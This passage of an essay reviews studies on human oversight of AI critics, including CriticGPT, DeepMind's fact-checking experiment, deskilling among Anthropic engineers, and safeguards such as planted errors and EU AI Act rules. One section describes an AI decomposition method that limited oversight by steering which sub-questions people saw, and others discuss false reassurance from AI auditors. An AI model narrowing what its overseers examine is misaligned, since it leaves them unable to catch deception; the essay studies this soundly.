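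Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors created training data for the model by planting subtle bugs in the code and rating criticisms of it. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

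Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete criticisms than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. But their criticisms were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, much as reviewers in the later code review experiment tended to stay with what the AI had found.

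In another test, OpenAI ran the critic on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic objected to an answer, a second person who saw its criticism found a serious problem in 24 percent of cases. Second raters without AI criticism found one in only 6 percent. The comparison overstates the critic's effect, because the 24 percent covers only answers it objected to, which were probably worse to begin with. Still, the critic found faults that the first raters had missed.

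McAleese and colleagues also warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. A developer that used the same critic to help all its raters could train its next model on judgments that share those biases. In both OpenAI studies, people had the AI's criticism while they checked the work, and neither study tested whether they could later find similar faults without it.

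### What people do when the critic is wrong

Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's criticism help people most. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1 percent. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain.

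The researchers then gave different groups different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Without help, people were right 67.3 percent of the time. Search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3 percent. No other form of help improved overall accuracy significantly.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right shows why. When it was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5 percent without the quotations and 64.0 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

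This happened even though the researchers told people in several places that the AI could mislead them. In a follow-up, they offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy, and people still relied too heavily on the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

Another result is evidence against the chain. When the researchers returned to the same pool of participants for a third round, individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Many people in the pool had used the AI fact-checker in between, so the experience does not seem to have ruined their ability to check AI-written text. But the researchers had no comparison group that had never used it. Participants had also practised on other fact-checking tasks, and the same individuals did not necessarily take part in every round. We therefore can't tell whether the AI helped them learn or they improved despite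 it.

Quotations no longer improved the accuracy of the more skilled participants, and the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered it. An organization that tested an AI critic on beginners could therefore keep using it after its staff had become more skilled and the critic had started to lower their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tried a different kind of help, showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's main answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But people did not do worse on the questions the model got wrong, so a stricter reading is that the suggestions failed to help them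 correct it.

Their third method shows how an AI system can limit oversight by deciding what people look at. The model divided each question into smaller ones, passed the hardest to people, and combined the answers. On 17 questions about whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously, this method never produced a correct final answer. The model had split the conversations by their apparent subject, such as gardening advice, and had not asked anyone whether the assistant was being deceptive. The same can happen when an AI critic comments on a paper's statistics but never mentions that the data might be fake. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one person who rated a paper from an AI critique worried that the critique might be biased or insufficiently checked.

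### What engineers say about their own skills

Some people who build AI systems worry about losing the ability to supervise them. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Some feared that their deeper technical skills would fade as they wrote less code. The study calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Anthropic's model Claude and may lose those skills by using it. Others said Claude let them work in areas they had known little about, and some did tasks without it to stay in practice.

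Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some felt distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple faults.

These reports are mostly about AI that writes code, so they may overstate the loss for engineers who write their own code and get AI comments on it. People also may not notice how their skills are changing. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a 2026 paper described below, cites research in which high school mathematics students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse on a later exam without realizing they had learned less. Engineers may likewise be losing skill without noticing, or worrying about a loss that has not happened. Anthropic could find out by having staff review code without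 AI once or twice a year.

### Judging first and hiding the verdict

The simplest safeguard is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it forces people to think about a problem when they might otherwise just accept an answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it reduced over-reliance. It also protects what Ghanem calls independence, since people who read the AI's verdict first no longer judge independently of it.

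Authors make a first judgment when they write a draft, but writing an argument is different from looking for its faults. They could also list the faults they suspect before reading the AI's comments. Over several months, these lists would show whether they were finding fewer faults on their own and which faults the AI kept missing. Nobody appears to have tested this. Making the lists would take time, and busy authors might write careless ones just to see the comments.

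Another safeguard is to let the AI criticize work but not rewrite it. No trial has directly compared criticism with rewriting while measuring people's later ability to oversee AI. The closest is the fact-checking experiment, in which people did best when the AI supplied evidence and left the verdict to them. This suggests withholding the AI's verdict as well as its rewrites. Explaining the verdict may not be a good substitute for withholding it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

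An AI code reviewer could do the equivalent by showing an input that makes the program crash and letting the programmer work out why. This would be slower, as it was in the fact-checking experiment, where people who saw the evidence took considerably longer per sentence than people without help. It also works only when the reviewer has evidence to show. A reviewer can cite earlier work to support a claim that a paper is unoriginal, but has little evidence to offer for finding it dull.

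### Reflecting on one's use of AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would use AI more carefully if they saw how they had been using it. They had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone, and the others had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when asked.

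After each problem, some participants read a short note, generated by a language model, that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. A fourth group with the assistant both received the notes and was scored this way.

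| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with notes | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The notes roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51). They seem to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking. After asking for one answer, people without notes asked for the next one 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people with notes. Reducing the points made people use the assistant less but had no significant effect on either outcome.

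The evidence for the notes is weaker than the paper's headline suggests. Maier and colleagues planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and got p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. The ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.22 to 1.00 for asking and 0.98 to 2.33 for test scores, are both compatible with no effect.

The experiment also did not find the skill loss that the notes were meant to prevent. People who had only the AI assistant scored 3 points lower than people with no assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who got notes did about as well as people with no assistant. The test came immediately after practice, so any longer-term effect is unknown.

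An AI critic could show authors a similar note, for example that it had pointed out nine of the last ten faults and they had found one. This might encourage them to reread their drafts, but the fraction experiment tested an assistant that gave answers, so its results may not apply to a critic.

### Planted errors and practice without AI

Planted errors can test whether people still check what an AI tells them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that such a test must measure whether people leave correct output alone, as well as how many errors they catch. If 10 of 100 AI-written answers are wrong, someone who rejects all 100 catches every error but is useless as an overseer, because they also reject the 90 correct answers.

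A test of how well people oversee AI also depends on which errors it includes. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs planted by people were harder to spot and usually more serious than those people had caught in ChatGPT's code. A person could do well on planted bugs and still miss the same mistakes as the AI, so a good test would include real mistakes that the AI had made and failed to notice.

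It should also include false reassurance, such as an AI critic approving a faulty paragraph. Liu and Gao found that AI auditors disputed fabricated alarms far more often than fabricated assurances, and people may do the same.

Planting errors in everyday work might also keep people alert, as the nonexistent article did for the participant in *Looks Fine to Me*, though this is one anecdote rather than a trial. Seeing mistakes can also make people reluctant to rely on an AI that is usually right. An organization would have to reveal each planted error soon afterwards to keep it out of the finished work and let people learn from it.

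Regular work without AI is the most direct way to keep a skill in practice, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations adopt procedures to preserve their staff's expertise. No trial has shown how much practice people need when AI critiques their work. Reviewing one project a month without AI might be enough to maintain an experienced programmer's skills but too little for a beginner. Either way, the monthly review would give the organization a record of how its staff perform without AI.

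### What laws and conferences require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or override it.

The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

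Article 14's duty to stay alert to automation bias may achieve little if organizations only warn people about the bias. Warnings did not stop people from following wrong verdicts in the fact-checking experiment, and in the NASA flight task, explaining automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Article 14 also concerns how people oversee a particular system, and doesn't require anyone to check whether years of having their work reviewed by AI elsewhere have changed what those people notice.

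In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They also distinguish checking single outputs from monitoring patterns over many cases. Monitoring patterns is needed when people and the AI share blind spots, because people can't report a fault that neither they nor the AI noticed. An organization could collect faults that customers or outside auditors found later and compare them with those its staff and its AI critic had each caught.

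Conferences handle AI in peer review differently. ICML 2026 banned language models for some reviewers and restricted them for others. AAAI-26 added an AI review to every paper, and ICLR 2025 gave reviewers AI feedback only after they had submitted a review.

A ban protects independent judgment only if reviewers obey it, and more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the 2026 ban admitted using a language model. The ICLR rule is easier to enforce because the conference controls when its feedback arrives. However, it can't stop reviewers from consulting another AI model first. None of these rules requires reviewers to show that they can find errors in a paper without AI. To test this, a conference could ask a random sample of reviewers each year to review a paper with known flaws, and repeat the test with papers written by AI.
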